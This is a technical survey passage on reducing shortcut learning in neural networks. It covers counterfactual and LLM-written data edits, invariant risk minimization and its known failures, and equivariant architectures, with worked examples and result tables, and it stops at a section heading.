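Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, compared training on the full set of 8,300 original and edited sentence pairs with training on 8,300 unedited ones. RoBERTa did no better on MNLI when trained on the edited set. On a test that adds the irrelevant phrase "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, it did worse even than when trained on only the 1,700 original examples from that set. Minimal edits repeat most of the original sentence, and Huang and colleagues point to the resulting lack of variety. The edited set contained 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the unedited set.

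Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020), in *More Bang for Your Buck*, had workers change a few words in yes/no questions so that the answer flipped. For a fixed number of training questions, replacing some of the questions written from scratch with edited versions made little difference on two of three test sets. Editing was worthwhile when it was cheap enough that the same budget paid for a larger dataset.

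These results are compatible with the gains that Kaushik and colleagues found. Joshi and He saw edited sentence pairs help on MNLI only when there were fewer than about 2,000 training examples, and Huang and colleagues used four times as many. The effect also depends on the model. In another of Joshi and He's comparisons, edits changed BERT's accuracy on MNLI from 59.7% to 60.2%, which is within the noise, but lowered RoBERTa's from 73.8% to 70.0%. A model with better pretraining may already use many core features, so edits that cover only some of them can do it more harm.

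The measured benefit of counterfactual data also depends on the test set, because edited test sets favour models trained on similar edits. In Kaushik and colleagues' own inference experiments, including edits while keeping the training set at 8,300 examples raised BERT's accuracy on pairs with edited premises from 44.6% to 64.6%, but lowered it on ordinary pairs from 77.8% to 73.5%.

### What invariance requires of ordinary data

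A model is counterfactually invariant if its output stays the same when the irrelevant attribute Z changes. A label-flipping pair holds Z fixed, so training on it never compares the outputs for two values of Z. The model stops using Z only because Z no longer predicts the label. Pairs that vary Z would enforce the invariance directly, but Veitch and colleagues note that such pairs can be hard to obtain for text. They instead train the model on ordinary data with Z recorded, and make it meet the statistical conditions that invariance implies.

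The right condition depends on whether the label causes the text or the reverse. A film review expresses an opinion the writer already holds, so the label (the star rating) causes the text. As in the two-number example, the output must then be independent of Z among examples with the same label. When the label is whether readers found a product review helpful, the text causes the label. Suppose Z is the review's sentiment, and it is linked to helpfulness only by a common cause, for example because book reviews are both more cheerful and more often marked helpful. The output must then be independent of Z across all examples. The two conditions generally conflict, so a designer has to know the causal direction to choose between them.

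Veitch and colleagues enforced each condition by adding a penalty to the loss. In one experiment they attached a string of x's to common words such as "the" in some product reviews, so that the altered words helped predict the star rating. With the correct penalty, swapping the altered words for normal ones, or the reverse, changed 1.4% of predictions. The best result with the wrong penalty was 2.8%, and that model was much less accurate. In a second experiment, with real variation in sentiment, a model trained with the wrong penalty was more sensitive to swapped adjectives than one trained with no penalty.

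They also applied the method to negation in MNLI, recording whether the second sentence of each pair contained a negation word. The correct penalty greatly improved worst-group accuracy and lowered overall accuracy only slightly. Specifying the negation shortcut therefore reduced the model's reliance on it, whereas crowdsourced edits made without specifying a shortcut had increased that reliance.

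Their theory also guarantees that, where the label causes the text, the invariant model that does best on the training data is also the best invariant model in any setting where only the spurious link between Z and the label has changed. A model without the invariance may still do better, because an invariant model can't use anything that Z influences. For example, enthusiasm may lead a reviewer to write a longer and more detailed review, which really is more helpful, but a model that must ignore enthusiasm can't use the extra detail.

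### Edits written by language models

If crowdworkers repeat a few patterns in their edits, language models might supply more variety. *COFFEQA* (2026) describes how researchers moved from human editors to specially trained generators, and then to prompted language models.

A language model can be just as repetitive. In *CORE*, Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-3 instructions and a few demonstrations and asked it to edit MNLI examples. Their software detected 1,400 negations among the edits. Adding the edited examples to the training data lowered accuracy from 68.2% to 64.4% on HANS, a test designed so that the word-overlap shortcut fails.

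Dixit and colleagues then searched millions of text excerpts for ones that suggested the opposite label, and told GPT-3 to use words from them in its edits. The number of negations fell to 691, and accuracy on HANS rose to 72.6%, even though about 40% of the edits in a hand-checked sample had the wrong label. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) achieved variety by allowing larger edits. In some settings, these worked better than human minimal edits for sentiment classification.

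Training on a varied set of edits still leaves gaps. In *Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals*, Balashankar, Wang and colleagues (2023) used a generator that produces eight types of edit on request. A sentiment classifier trained on all eight made errors on about 2% of edited sentences. When they left one type out of training, the error rate on that type was 5% to 13%, depending on the type. With no edits in training, it was 17% to 21%. Training on the other seven types therefore gave much of the benefit, a better result than Joshi and He got with one type at a time.

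Work from 2025 tends to build the choice of edits into the method. *SALAD* (2025) uses a simple prompt, but tells the language model which kinds of word affect the label. For natural language inference, it only turns entailments into contradictions and vice versa, which leaves out the neutral class. *CoBA* (2025) abandons minimal edits. It has a language model break a text into short statements of fact, which form the basis for new text that counters several biases at once.

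*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) searches the training data for word pairs that are strongly tied to one label. A language model then rewrites the premise to flip the label while the hypothesis stays the same, so each suspicious word pair appears with conflicting labels. This deals with the shortcuts found by the search, but it loses the main advantage of label-flipping edits, which is that they don't require anyone to identify the shortcuts first.

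*Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), the most direct recent test, gives little reason to think that prompting alone is enough. Three open-weight models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, edited text in six languages. The models often just inserted "not", which frequently failed to change the label, and they sometimes returned the text unaltered. On English inference examples, their edits changed a classifier's prediction only 43% to 51% of the time. On a topic-classification task, the English figure was 87% to 92%, but many edits that changed the prediction had not changed the true topic, so they added wrong labels to the training data.

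The effect on training was correspondingly uneven. When Wang and colleagues trained a classifier on all six languages, adding the edits raised its accuracy on English inference from 72.2% to between 73.5% and 74.6%, depending on which model wrote them. In Swahili, accuracy fell from 59.0% to between 55.2% and 57.7%.

The best models available in late 2026 are far stronger than the ones in this study and would probably get more of the labels right, but it is less clear that they would vary their edits without help. In Dixit and colleagues' experiment, the variety came from the retrieved text, since GPT-3 was the editor both with and without it.

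## Invariant risk minimization: comparing environments

Label-flipping edits require someone who understands the core feature. Invariant risk minimization (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, requires just a record of which environment each example came from. It keeps only the features whose best predictor is the same in every environment.

Engineers usually pool examples from all sources and shuffle them so that the training and test sets look alike, which discards the record of where each example came from. Suppose 80% of the cow photographs from one country show green pasture, and 90% of those from another. In the pooled data, cows and grass are strongly linked. Engineers can see that the strength of the link varies only if they keep the two countries separate. That variation suggests the link may not hold elsewhere.

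### The two-level objective

As before, Φ is the network's summary of the input and w is the final step. If R_e is the average loss in environment e, the objective is

minimise over Φ and w: Σ R_e(w∘Φ), summed over the training environments,

subject to: w minimises R_e(w̄∘Φ) over all possible final steps w̄, for every training environment e.

The sum is the ordinary training objective, with each environment counted equally. The constraint requires the shared final step to be the best possible one for every environment. If a shortcut predicts the label strongly at one hospital and weakly at another, the best final step differs between the two hospitals, so Φ has to leave the shortcut out. Minimizing the sum also rules out models that satisfy the constraint by ignoring the input.

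The problem has two levels because checking the constraint means solving a separate minimisation in each environment, and every change to Φ changes all of them. That is impractical for a deep network, so Arjovsky and colleagues replaced the constraint with a penalty. They called the result IRMv1:

minimise over Φ: Σ [ R_e(Φ) + λ · (d/dw R_e(w·Φ) at w = 1)² ].

Φ is now the whole network, and its output is the prediction. The final step has shrunk to a single number w, fixed at 1, which multiplies that output. The derivative measures whether scaling all the predictions slightly up or down would reduce the loss in environment e. For the usual convex losses, if the derivative is zero in every environment, then w = 1 is the best multiplier in all of them. The number λ sets how much accuracy the network should give up to bring these derivatives closer to zero.

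The penalty uses a derivative rather than the distance between w and the best final step for each environment, because the derivative changes smoothly as Φ shrinks a shortcut towards zero. The best final step grows to compensate for the shrinking, so the distance would grow without limit and then drop suddenly when the shortcut disappears completely. Training by small steps can't cross such a jump. Fixing w at 1 also prevents the network from shrinking Φ and enlarging w, which would drive the penalty towards zero without changing any predictions.

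### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRMv1 on Colored MNIST, which they made from a standard set of handwritten digits. They put the digits 0–4 in one class and 5–9 in the other, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so that no rule based on shape could be right more than 75% of the time. They then coloured each digit red or green to match its label, but gave the wrong colour to 20% of digits in the first training environment, 10% in the second and 90% in the test environment. In training, colour therefore predicted the label better than shape did.

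| Model | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey digits | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible rule using shape alone | 75% | 75% |

IRMv1 came within about six points of a network trained without colour, using only the difference between the 10% and 20% environments. But the experiment was about as favourable as possible, because there was one shortcut and only its link with the label differed between the environments.

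Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that the choice of training settings also favoured IRMv1 in the comparison. Arjovsky and colleagues had chosen IRMv1's settings partly by its accuracy in the test environment, and those for ordinary training arbitrarily. When Kamath and colleagues gave both methods random settings and trained with squared error, IRMv1 still had a much lower test loss. But when they selected the IRMv1 network with the best training objective, as someone without test data would have to, it did worse on the test than a model that always outputs zero.

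### A shortcut that passes the test

Arjovsky and colleagues left open whether a model could rely on a shortcut and still satisfy both terms of IRMv1. The two-number example shows that it can. Suppose r is still y + noise in both environments, but s has mean 2y in environment A and 0.5y in environment B, and all the noise has variance 1. With squared error, the best coefficient for a model that uses only s is the average of s·y divided by the average of s², which is 2/(4 + 1) = 0.4 in A and 0.5/(0.25 + 1) = 0.4 in B.

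| | Environment A | Environment B |
|---|---|---|
| Best coefficient on s | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Squared error using s | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Squared error using r | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Best guess of y when s = 1 | 0.96 | 0.46 |

The shortcut is far more informative in A, but the best multiplier is the same in both environments, so the penalty is zero. If λ is so large that the penalty must be zero, only three linear models remain: 0.5·r, 0.4·s, and the model that always outputs zero. When both environments count equally, r and s tie with an average error of 0.50. If A supplies 60% of the pooled data and every example counts equally, s has the lower error, 0.44 against 0.50, so IRMv1 keeps the shortcut and discards the core feature.

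Ordinary training on the same pooled data would have given weights of about 0.31 to r and 0.28 to s. If s later reverses to −y + noise, that model is right 53% of the time, while the model IRMv1 selects is right only 16% of the time.

The last row of the table shows how to catch the shortcut. The best guess of y, given s, is tanh(2s) in A and tanh(0.5s) in B. These curves differ, but fitting a straight line to each gives the same line. The full principle allows any final step w, so it would reject s.

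Kamath and colleagues proved that the same gap exists in a simplified Colored MNIST with a two-bit input, one bit for shape and one for colour. With the original error rates, the linear version finds the same predictor as the full principle. They then made shape more reliable than colour, with shape wrong 10% of the time and colour wrong 20% of the time in one training environment and 25% in the other. The table gives the loss (half the squared error) of each method's solution, assuming unlimited data.

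| Environment | Ordinary training | Full IRM | Linear version | Always zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour wrong 20% of the time | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Colour wrong 25% of the time | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Colour wrong 90% of the time (test) | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.50 |

The linear version relied on colour more than ordinary training did, and raising λ increased that reliance. The result would have been the same with any number of added training environments in which colour was wrong less than 28% of the time. The failure was milder with real coloured digits and a small network, where IRMv1 did about as well as ordinary training.

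With limited data, even a core feature's relation to the label differs slightly between environments, so a strict test may reject every feature. Kamath and colleagues imitated sampling noise by shifting the probabilities in a three-environment example by at most 0.005. The strict linear version had found the right predictor before the shift, but afterward it returned zero for every input. A moderate λ avoids this, but nobody has a principled way to choose one without seeing test data.

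### How many environments are enough?

Arjovsky and colleagues proved a guarantee for linear data. Suppose the input has d numbers and Φ compresses them to k independent combinations. If there are more than about d − k + d/k training environments, and they differ enough, any predictor that passes the test in all of them will also pass in every other environment the theorem allows. With d = 100 and k = 10, this requires about 100 environments. Arjovsky and colleagues call this requirement pessimistic because two environments were enough in Colored MNIST.

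Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, found exactly how many environments IRM needs to avoid shortcuts in a classification model. Like Joshi and He, they assumed that the label shifts the means of Gaussian core and shortcut features, but they let the shortcut means vary between environments. The observed data are a linear mixture of all these features. If there are more environments than shortcut features, IRM finds the best predictor that uses only core features. Otherwise, the solution with the lowest loss uses shortcuts.

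We can see why by splitting the shortcut in the running example into two features. Let s₁ have mean 2y in environment A and y in B, and let s₂ have mean y in A and 2y in B. Each feature alone fails the test, but their sum has mean 3y and variance 2 in both environments, so it passes even the full, nonlinear test. The sum is also right 98% of the time in training, compared with 84% for r. With a third environment, the sum would fail unless the two means also added up to 3y there, but a third shortcut feature would create a new combination that passes.

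The sum does not use r. Rosenfeld and colleagues proved more generally that when the shortcuts are informative enough, some model that uses only shortcuts passes the test and beats the best core-feature model in training.

This is discouraging for the chest X-rays. Zech and colleagues found that the hospital could be identified from most individual regions of an NIH scan, so there are probably far more shortcut features than hospitals in any realistic study. Too few environments give only a partial specification of what to ignore, because they show only some of the ways shortcuts can vary.

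The number of environments needed depends on how they differ. Kamath and colleagues proved that if the input can take only finitely many values, and the environments come from one family that varies smoothly enough, almost any two of them are enough for the full version of IRM. This is why two environments were enough to rule out colour in their two-bit example, with no restriction on the final step.

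### Why the guarantees stop at linear models

In the linear proofs, each new environment removes one degree of freedom, until only the core features are left. Arjovsky and colleagues could not extend this argument to nonlinear networks, and Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a counterexample.

When there are many shortcut features, nearly all the examples from one environment lie in a thin shell around that environment's average. A flexible network can draw a ball around each training environment, use only core features inside the balls, and behave like an ordinarily trained network everywhere else. Almost no training examples fall outside the balls, so the penalty is tiny and shrinks exponentially as the number of shortcut features grows. The number of examples needed to tell this network apart from a truly invariant one also grows exponentially.

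If a new environment's average is far enough from those of all the old ones, almost all of its data falls outside the balls. There the network makes the same predictions as an ordinarily trained one, and nearly all of them are wrong if the shortcuts have reversed strongly enough. IRM would then work only in environments similar to the training ones, where ordinary training already does reasonably well.

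The theorem proves that such a network exists and scores well on IRMv1's objective, but not that training would find it. A network may well learn something simpler than a set of balls. The counterexample therefore rules out a general guarantee but does not show how IRM performs in practice.

### Tests against ordinary training

In *IRM—when it works and when it doesn't* (NeurIPS 2021), Dranker, He and Belinkov tested invariant risk minimization on natural language inference, moving step by step from a toy problem to real text. Each experiment had two training environments, in which the shortcut agreed with the label at different rates. The table shows results on test examples where the shortcut points to the wrong answer.

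| Data | Shortcut | Ordinary training | IRMv1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strings of letters | An added letter | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Real sentences | An added marker | 79.2% | 83.5% |
| Real sentences | Clues in the hypothesis alone | 62.6% | 65.1% |
| Real sentences | Word overlap | 62.7% | 64.1% |

The last row gives F1 scores, which balance missed cases against false alarms, and the other rows give accuracy. On real sentences, IRMv1's advantage shrank from 100 points to between one and three, partly because the model used there, BERT, never relied on the shortcut alone. IRMv1 did not fully discard the marker, since a model trained without markers scored 88.9% on the same test. For word overlap, IRMv1's advantage is smaller than the variation between runs.

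Despite these gains, IRMv1 did worse than ordinary training on other examples. With clues in the hypothesis, it scored 91.4% on examples where the shortcut gave the right answer, compared with 97.4% for ordinary training. On examples without a strong clue, it scored 82.6%, compared with 84.5%. A model that ignores the shortcut is expected to lose accuracy where the shortcut helps, but the second drop suggests that IRMv1 also lost some of the core signal.

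Dranker and colleagues created the environments for natural shortcuts by training a model that saw only the shortcut, such as the hypothesis without its premise. They used its predictions to sort the examples, which they mixed in chosen proportions. This meant they had to identify the shortcut in advance, which IRM is supposed to make unnecessary. The benefit also did not carry over to independently made tests. IRMv1 did worse than ordinary training on HANS and about the same on the edited premises that Kaushik and colleagues collected.

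IRMv1 did best when the shortcut was strong, most examples contained it and there was plenty of data. With less data, some runs fell to near-chance accuracy, but engineers can detect this failure from the training environments.

The best-known negative result for IRM comes from DomainBed, a suite built by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who also co-wrote the original IRM paper. DomainBed compares methods for generalising to new environments on image classification. It tunes every method under the same rules, which removes the kind of advantage that IRMv1 had in the original Colored MNIST experiment. According to Dranker and colleagues' summary, ordinary training outperformed all the other methods with careful tuning and model selection.

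### Repairs

Defenders of the approach reply that these failures belong to IRMv1 and not to the idea of comparing environments. Several have therefore changed the penalty. Risk extrapolation, which Krueger and colleagues published in 2021, compares the losses themselves. Its simpler form is

minimise over Φ: Σ R_e(Φ) + β · variance of R_e(Φ) across environments.

In the running example, the model 0.4·s has losses of 0.20 and 0.80, so this penalty penalizes the shortcut that IRMv1 missed. It does not solve the problem completely, because 0.5·r + 0.4·s has a loss of 0.50 in both environments, the same as 0.5·r. It also penalizes a core feature if one hospital has a noisier scanner. Rosenfeld and colleagues report that their negative theorems extend to this family of methods.

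Yoshida and Slavakis (2025) attributed some of IRMv1's problems to large networks in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*. They proved that the squared derivative in each environment is at most 2Lδ, where δ is the total training loss and L limits how fast the derivative can change. A network big enough to fit the training data almost perfectly therefore has almost no penalty, whatever features it uses.

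Their repair squares the derivative for each example before averaging, so positive and negative derivatives can no longer cancel. It also penalises the variance of this quantity across environments, an idea borrowed from risk extrapolation. The new penalty is no longer a pure test of invariance, since even 0.5·r has a positive penalty in the running example, but it is harder for a network to satisfy by accident.

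| Test accuracy | Colored MNIST | Colored FashionMNIST | PACS | VLCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 30.9% | 28.4% | 76.7% | 57.7% |
| IRMv1 | 64.7% | 74.3% | 75.5% | 58.4% |
| With the new penalty | 68.1% | 74.8% | 75.9% | 58.4% |

On average, the repaired method beats ordinary training by about 21 points, but nearly all of that gain comes from the two datasets with artificial colours. The other two, PACS and VLCS, are collections of ordinary images from several sources. On PACS, ordinary training came first, though the repaired method's results varied by several points between runs. On VLCS, the difference was under one point.

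Other repairs adjust the strength of the penalty or the weight of each example. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Total Variation Based Invariant Risk Minimization* (Wang, Lai and Zhong, 2025) makes the penalty strength, λ, trainable. One set of parameters adjusts λ to maximize the penalty, while the network is trained to minimize the total loss. *Environment-Conditioned Tail Reweighting for Invariant Learning Under Mixed Shifts* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) builds on this by giving more weight to difficult examples within each environment, in both the loss and the penalty.

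On CelebA celebrity photographs with an artificially strengthened shortcut, the 2026 method reached 73.6% accuracy in the worst environment and the 2025 method reached 72.8%. This difference is well within the variation between runs. In a separate comparison, the 2026 method scored 73.9% and risk extrapolation scored 60.1%. Results on a harder synthetic test were unstable. The 2026 method's worst-environment accuracy averaged 42%, with a standard deviation of 22 points over five runs that varied both the data and the training.

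### Where the method stands in 2026

*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, May 2026), a text benchmark, produced results similar to DomainBed's. It covered a problem much like the pneumonia scans, in which the source of a document predicts its label. The data were two collections of clinical notes and one of hate speech, each drawn from two sources. In training, the positive label was about four times as common in one source as in the other, and the test reversed the imbalance. Every method got the same number of random searches for good settings.

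Worst-group accuracy, averaged over the three collections, was 57% for ordinary training and 59% for IRM. Downsampling, which discards training examples until the label is equally common in both sources, reached 65%, the best of the 18 methods compared. Like IRM, it requires the source of each example.

One likely reason for IRM's poor results is that its condition does not suit this problem. Suppose r measures signs of pneumonia, as in the running example, and the pneumonia rates are those in the study by Zech and colleagues, 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.2% at the NIH. A scan with r = 1 then has a 79% chance of showing pneumonia at Mount Sinai but only an 8% chance at the NIH, because the disease is much rarer there. The best predictor based on the core feature therefore differs between hospitals, so IRM penalises it. Colored MNIST avoided this difficulty because both labels were equally common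 in every environment. Downsampling creates the same balance in real data, and equal pneumonia rates had a similar benefit in the experiment by Zech and colleagues.

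## Architectural constraints: building the invariance in

Data augmentation, counterfactual data and invariant risk minimization are meant to make a shortcut less useful during training, but the network can still learn to use it. An architectural constraint limits the network to functions that don't depend on the irrelevant feature, so no training signal can reintroduce the dependence.

### Removing the input

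The simplest constraint is to withhold the feature. In the two-number example, a model that receives only r cannot use the shortcut s, so its accuracy stays at 84% when s reverses.

This works when the feature has its own place in the input, like a column in a spreadsheet. The traces a hospital leaves in its X-rays don't have one.

Sometimes a designer can rewrite the input to remove irrelevant information. In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh trained networks to predict a molecule's energy and the forces on its atoms. Neither depends on where the molecule is, so Ngo and Ravanbakhsh moved every molecule's centre of mass to the same point. One of their networks, GemNet-OC, uses the distances and angles between atoms, which stay the same when the molecule moves or rotates.

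### Averaging over transformed copies

Suppose G is a group of transformations, such as the four quarter-turns of an image (0°, 90°, 180° and 270°), and f is any network. The averaged model is

f̄(x) = (1/|G|) · Σ f(gx), summed over every g in G,

where |G| is the number of transformations.

If f gives the four turned copies of an image the scores 0.9, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2, the averaged model outputs 0.6. Turning the image first only reorders the scores to 0.6, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.9, so the average is still 0.6. Rommel, Moreau and Gramfort (2022) give the general proof in *Deep invariant networks with differentiable augmentation layers*. Replacing x with ux, for any u in G, turns the terms f(gx) into f(gux). Because transformations in a group can be combined and undone, gu runs through every member of G exactly once as g does, so the sum has the same terms in a different order.

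In the two-number example, let G contain two transformations: leaving s alone and flipping its sign. The average is

½ · [(a·r + b·s) + (a·r − b·s)] = a·r,

so the shortcut disappears whatever the value of b. Averaging even rescues the ordinarily trained model, with weights (1/3, 1/3), which then scores 84% when s reverses instead of 50%. A nonlinear network could still use the size of s, because flipping the sign does not change it.

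The averaged model runs f once for each transformation, so averaging over four rotations takes four times the computation. There are infinitely many rotation angles, so engineers average over a sample and get approximate invariance. Lyle and colleagues proved that, for the usual convex losses, averaging never raises the loss over the transformed copies. They therefore recommend averaging at test time, even for a network trained with ordinary augmentation. But a network trained with averaging can come to depend on it. When they used a sampled average to train a network on rotated pictures of clothing, its loss on single copies rose during training, and only the average reached a low loss.

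### Stacking equivariant layers

The third construction makes each layer equivariant, so that its output transforms in step with its input. For a layer h, this means

h(gx) = g′h(x) for every g in G and every x,

where g′ is the change to the output that corresponds to g. A convolutional layer, for example, slides the same small filter across the whole image, so shifting the image shifts the filter's responses by the same amount.

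Equivariant layers can be stacked because each one passes the transformation to the next in a predictable form. A final invariant layer, such as one that takes the largest response, then discards the transformation.

A four-pixel image is enough to show this for quarter-turns. If we list the pixels clockwise from the top left, a clockwise quarter-turn moves each number one place along and the last number to the front. The first layer subtracts the top-right pixel from the top-left one, then applies the same filter in its three other orientations, giving four responses. The second layer subtracts the next response from each one, wrapping around from the last to the first. The final layer takes the maximum.

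| Image | First layer | Second layer | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 1, 0, 2 | 4, 1, −2, −3 | 3, 3, 1, −7 | 3 |
| The same image after a quarter-turn: 2, 5, 1, 0 | −3, 4, 1, −2 | −7, 3, 3, 1 | 3 |
| A different image: 5, 1, 4, 6 | 4, −3, −2, 1 | 7, −1, −3, −3 | 7 |

Turning the image shifts the numbers in both layers by one place, and the output stays at 3. The last row shows why the network should take the maximum only at the end. Both images have a largest first-layer response of 4, so a network that kept only that number could not tell them apart.

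Real networks work similarly. In *Rotation Equivariant CNNs for Digital Pathology* (2018), the internal responses come in groups of four, one for each orientation, and a final layer pools them. In *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2016), Cohen and Welling tested both designs on rotated handwritten digits. A network that discarded orientation after every layer did better than an ordinary convolutional network, but significantly worse than one that kept orientation until the end. They halved the number of filters in the network that kept orientation, so that it had about as many weights as the ordinary one.

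### What the guarantee covers

None of these arguments depends on the training data, the weights or the input x, so the invariance holds on every input, including images unlike any in training. Invariance learned from augmentation can fail on such images, as it did for Moskalev and colleagues. In a similar test, Lyle and colleagues trained networks on digits in four orientations. As the outputs became more consistent on rotated digits, they became less consistent on rotated pictures of clothing. Averaging over the four rotations would have reduced the variation to exactly zero.

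Built-in invariance doesn't depend on the network's size either. When Rommel and colleagues trained very small networks to ignore slight changes in a wave's frequency, the smallest networks gained less invariance from augmentation than the larger ones did. Networks that averaged over altered copies of the input were almost perfectly invariant at every size.

The guarantee says nothing about accuracy, though. An invariant network can give an unfamiliar image the same wrong answer in all four orientations.

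Practical designs also break the symmetry in small ways. Convolutional networks usually shrink their internal images by keeping only some positions, such as every second one. Suppose a filter's responses at four neighbouring positions are 0, 9, 0 and 0, and the network keeps the first and third, which are both 0. If the image shifts right by one pixel, the responses become 0, 0, 9 and 0, and the network keeps 0 and 9. The largest kept response changes from 0 to 9, so the network is only approximately invariant to shifts. *Sample Efficient Semantic Segmentation using Rotation Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2018) indicates that skipping positions can also affect equivariance in networks built for rotations.

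The choice of group is another source of approximation. The digit classifier in *Symmetries in PAC-Bayesian Learning* (2025) uses eight orientations, so it is exactly equivariant to rotations by multiples of 45° but only approximately equivariant to rotations in between.

### Does it still help at scale?

Small networks trained with augmentation can beat flip-invariant ones on small photographs, so exact symmetry does not guarantee better accuracy. A common view is that it helps most when data are scarce, and that a large enough network will learn the symmetry anyway. In *Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) tested this on simulated scenes of three to ten rigid objects that move under gravity and collide. A network had to use the objects' surfaces at two moments to predict their positions at the next. Rotating or shifting the whole scene, including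 the direction of gravity, should rotate or shift the predicted positions in the same way.

One study compared a standard transformer with one that is equivariant to rotations, reflections and shifts. With little data, the equivariant transformer did much better. Augmentation closed the gap when the standard transformer trained for thousands of passes over the same examples. When there was enough data to train on each example only once, augmentation made no difference, and the equivariant transformer still did better.

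Its advantage held at every training budget they tested, from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. The best loss L for a budget of C operations followed these curves:

standard: L = 1.03 / C^0.268

equivariant: L = 0.14 / C^0.236

The equivariant model's loss was about half the standard transformer's throughout. On its own scaling curve, the standard transformer would need about 13 times as much computation to halve its loss. The two models' exponents are close enough that the true ratio may be constant.

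This was only one task, and the budgets count theoretical operations. Two models with the same count could differ tenfold in actual training time, and the equivariant transformer used the hardware less efficiently.

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found a larger effect, in which the advantage grew with scale. They trained four kinds of network on up to 34 million examples of molecules and fitted the loss to a constant times C^(−γ), where C is the amount of computation and a larger γ means that the loss falls faster as computation increases.

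| Network | How it handles rotation | γ |
|---|---|---|
| Plain message-passing network | No constraint | 0.14 |
| EGNN | Equivariant vectors | 0.17 |
| GemNet-OC | Invariant distances and angles | 0.26 |
| eSEN | Higher-order equivariant features | 0.40 |

Ten times as much computation cuts the plain network's loss by about 28% and eSEN's by about 60%. The networks ranked in the same order when compared by training time on identical hardware. Training the plain network on five extra rotated copies of each molecule did not improve γ. Averaging its predictions over rotations at test time lowered the loss by a constant factor but did not change γ.

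But symmetry alone cannot explain these differences. EGNN is exactly equivariant to rotations, yet it scales only slightly better than the plain network. Raising the order of eSEN's features from 2 to 4 improved γ, although eSEN is equivariant at either setting. The networks that scale best also describe the geometry in more detail. GemNet-OC's messages, for example, combine information from four atoms at a time. The experiment shows that some equivariant designs scale very well, but not how much of that comes from the constraint.

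### The case for leaving the symmetry out

Some of the most successful models of molecules have abandoned equivariance. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure predictor, had it built in. In *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) left it out for simplicity. They had found that removing most of the complexity of AlphaFold 2's structure module barely reduced its accuracy, and concluded that the architecture did not need the symmetry. AlphaFold 3's final module works directly on atom coordinates, and they trained it with random rotations and shifts. AlphaFold 3 was more accurate than AlphaFold 2 on proteins, but the two models differ in so many ways that the improvement is little evidence about the effect of equivariance.

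Force prediction provides a closer comparison. In *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026) trained PET, a transformer-based network without built-in rotation symmetry. On a benchmark for finding stable materials, it scored 0.924, against 0.925 for eSEN, the network that scaled best in Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's experiments. On a molecular dataset, PET had lower energy errors than eSEN in all seven categories and lower force errors in five. PET needed three times as many passes through the data, but its speed suggests total computation was similar.

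So unconstrained networks do not all scale as poorly as Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's plain network. However, PET has built-in invariance to shifts and to the order in which the atoms are listed, so it is not entirely unconstrained. Its materials scores also come from averaging over a grid of rotations, which made a significant difference only to the accuracy of the predicted crystal geometries.

Bigi and colleagues estimate which symmetries a network can learn by counting how many altered copies would cover the possibilities at a resolution of 0.1 ångström. Rotations of an atom's surroundings, out to a distance of 4 ångströms, need about

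4π · 4² / 0.1² ≈ 20,000 copies.

Learning rotational symmetry from data is feasible, especially since a large dataset already contains similar arrangements of atoms in many orientations. But listing 30 neighbouring atoms in every order would take 30! copies, or about 10³², so nearly all designs build in the symmetry under reordering.

The transformer architecture may also make rotations unusually easy to learn. Its main operation, attention, compares inputs by taking inner products of vectors, which don't change when both vectors are rotated together. In *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to classify three-dimensional shapes. A few altered copies of each shape were enough to teach invariance to rotation, shifting or resizing. Combinations of these were harder to learn on one dataset, and general stretching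 and shearing were much harder even with many copies. The researchers suggest that augmentation works so well in molecular modelling partly because the symmetries there happen to suit transformers.

The tasks also differ in what counts as an error. AlphaFold 3 may return a protein in any orientation, since a rotated structure is equally correct, but a predicted force must point the right way relative to the atoms. Molecular conformer generation, which predicts the three-dimensional shapes a molecule can take, is more like the protein task. *Recurrent Equivariant Constraint Modulation* (Pertigkiozoglou, Petrache and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of one such model. The equivariant version recovered 80.8% of the known shapes, and 75.3% of its proposals were close to a real one. The unconstrained version scored 79.9% and 76.5%, so the constraint hardly matters when the rest of the design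 is this similar.

Exact symmetry can even be a disadvantage. The body-centred cubic arrangement of titanium atoms is unstable, but its symmetry makes the forces on the atoms cancel exactly, so a simulation with an equivariant model stays stuck there. PET's small symmetry errors were enough to push the crystal towards a more stable structure. These errors can also cause software that classifies crystals by their symmetry to misclassify them, so Bigi and colleagues recommend looser tolerances or averaging over rotations.

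### When the symmetry is wrong

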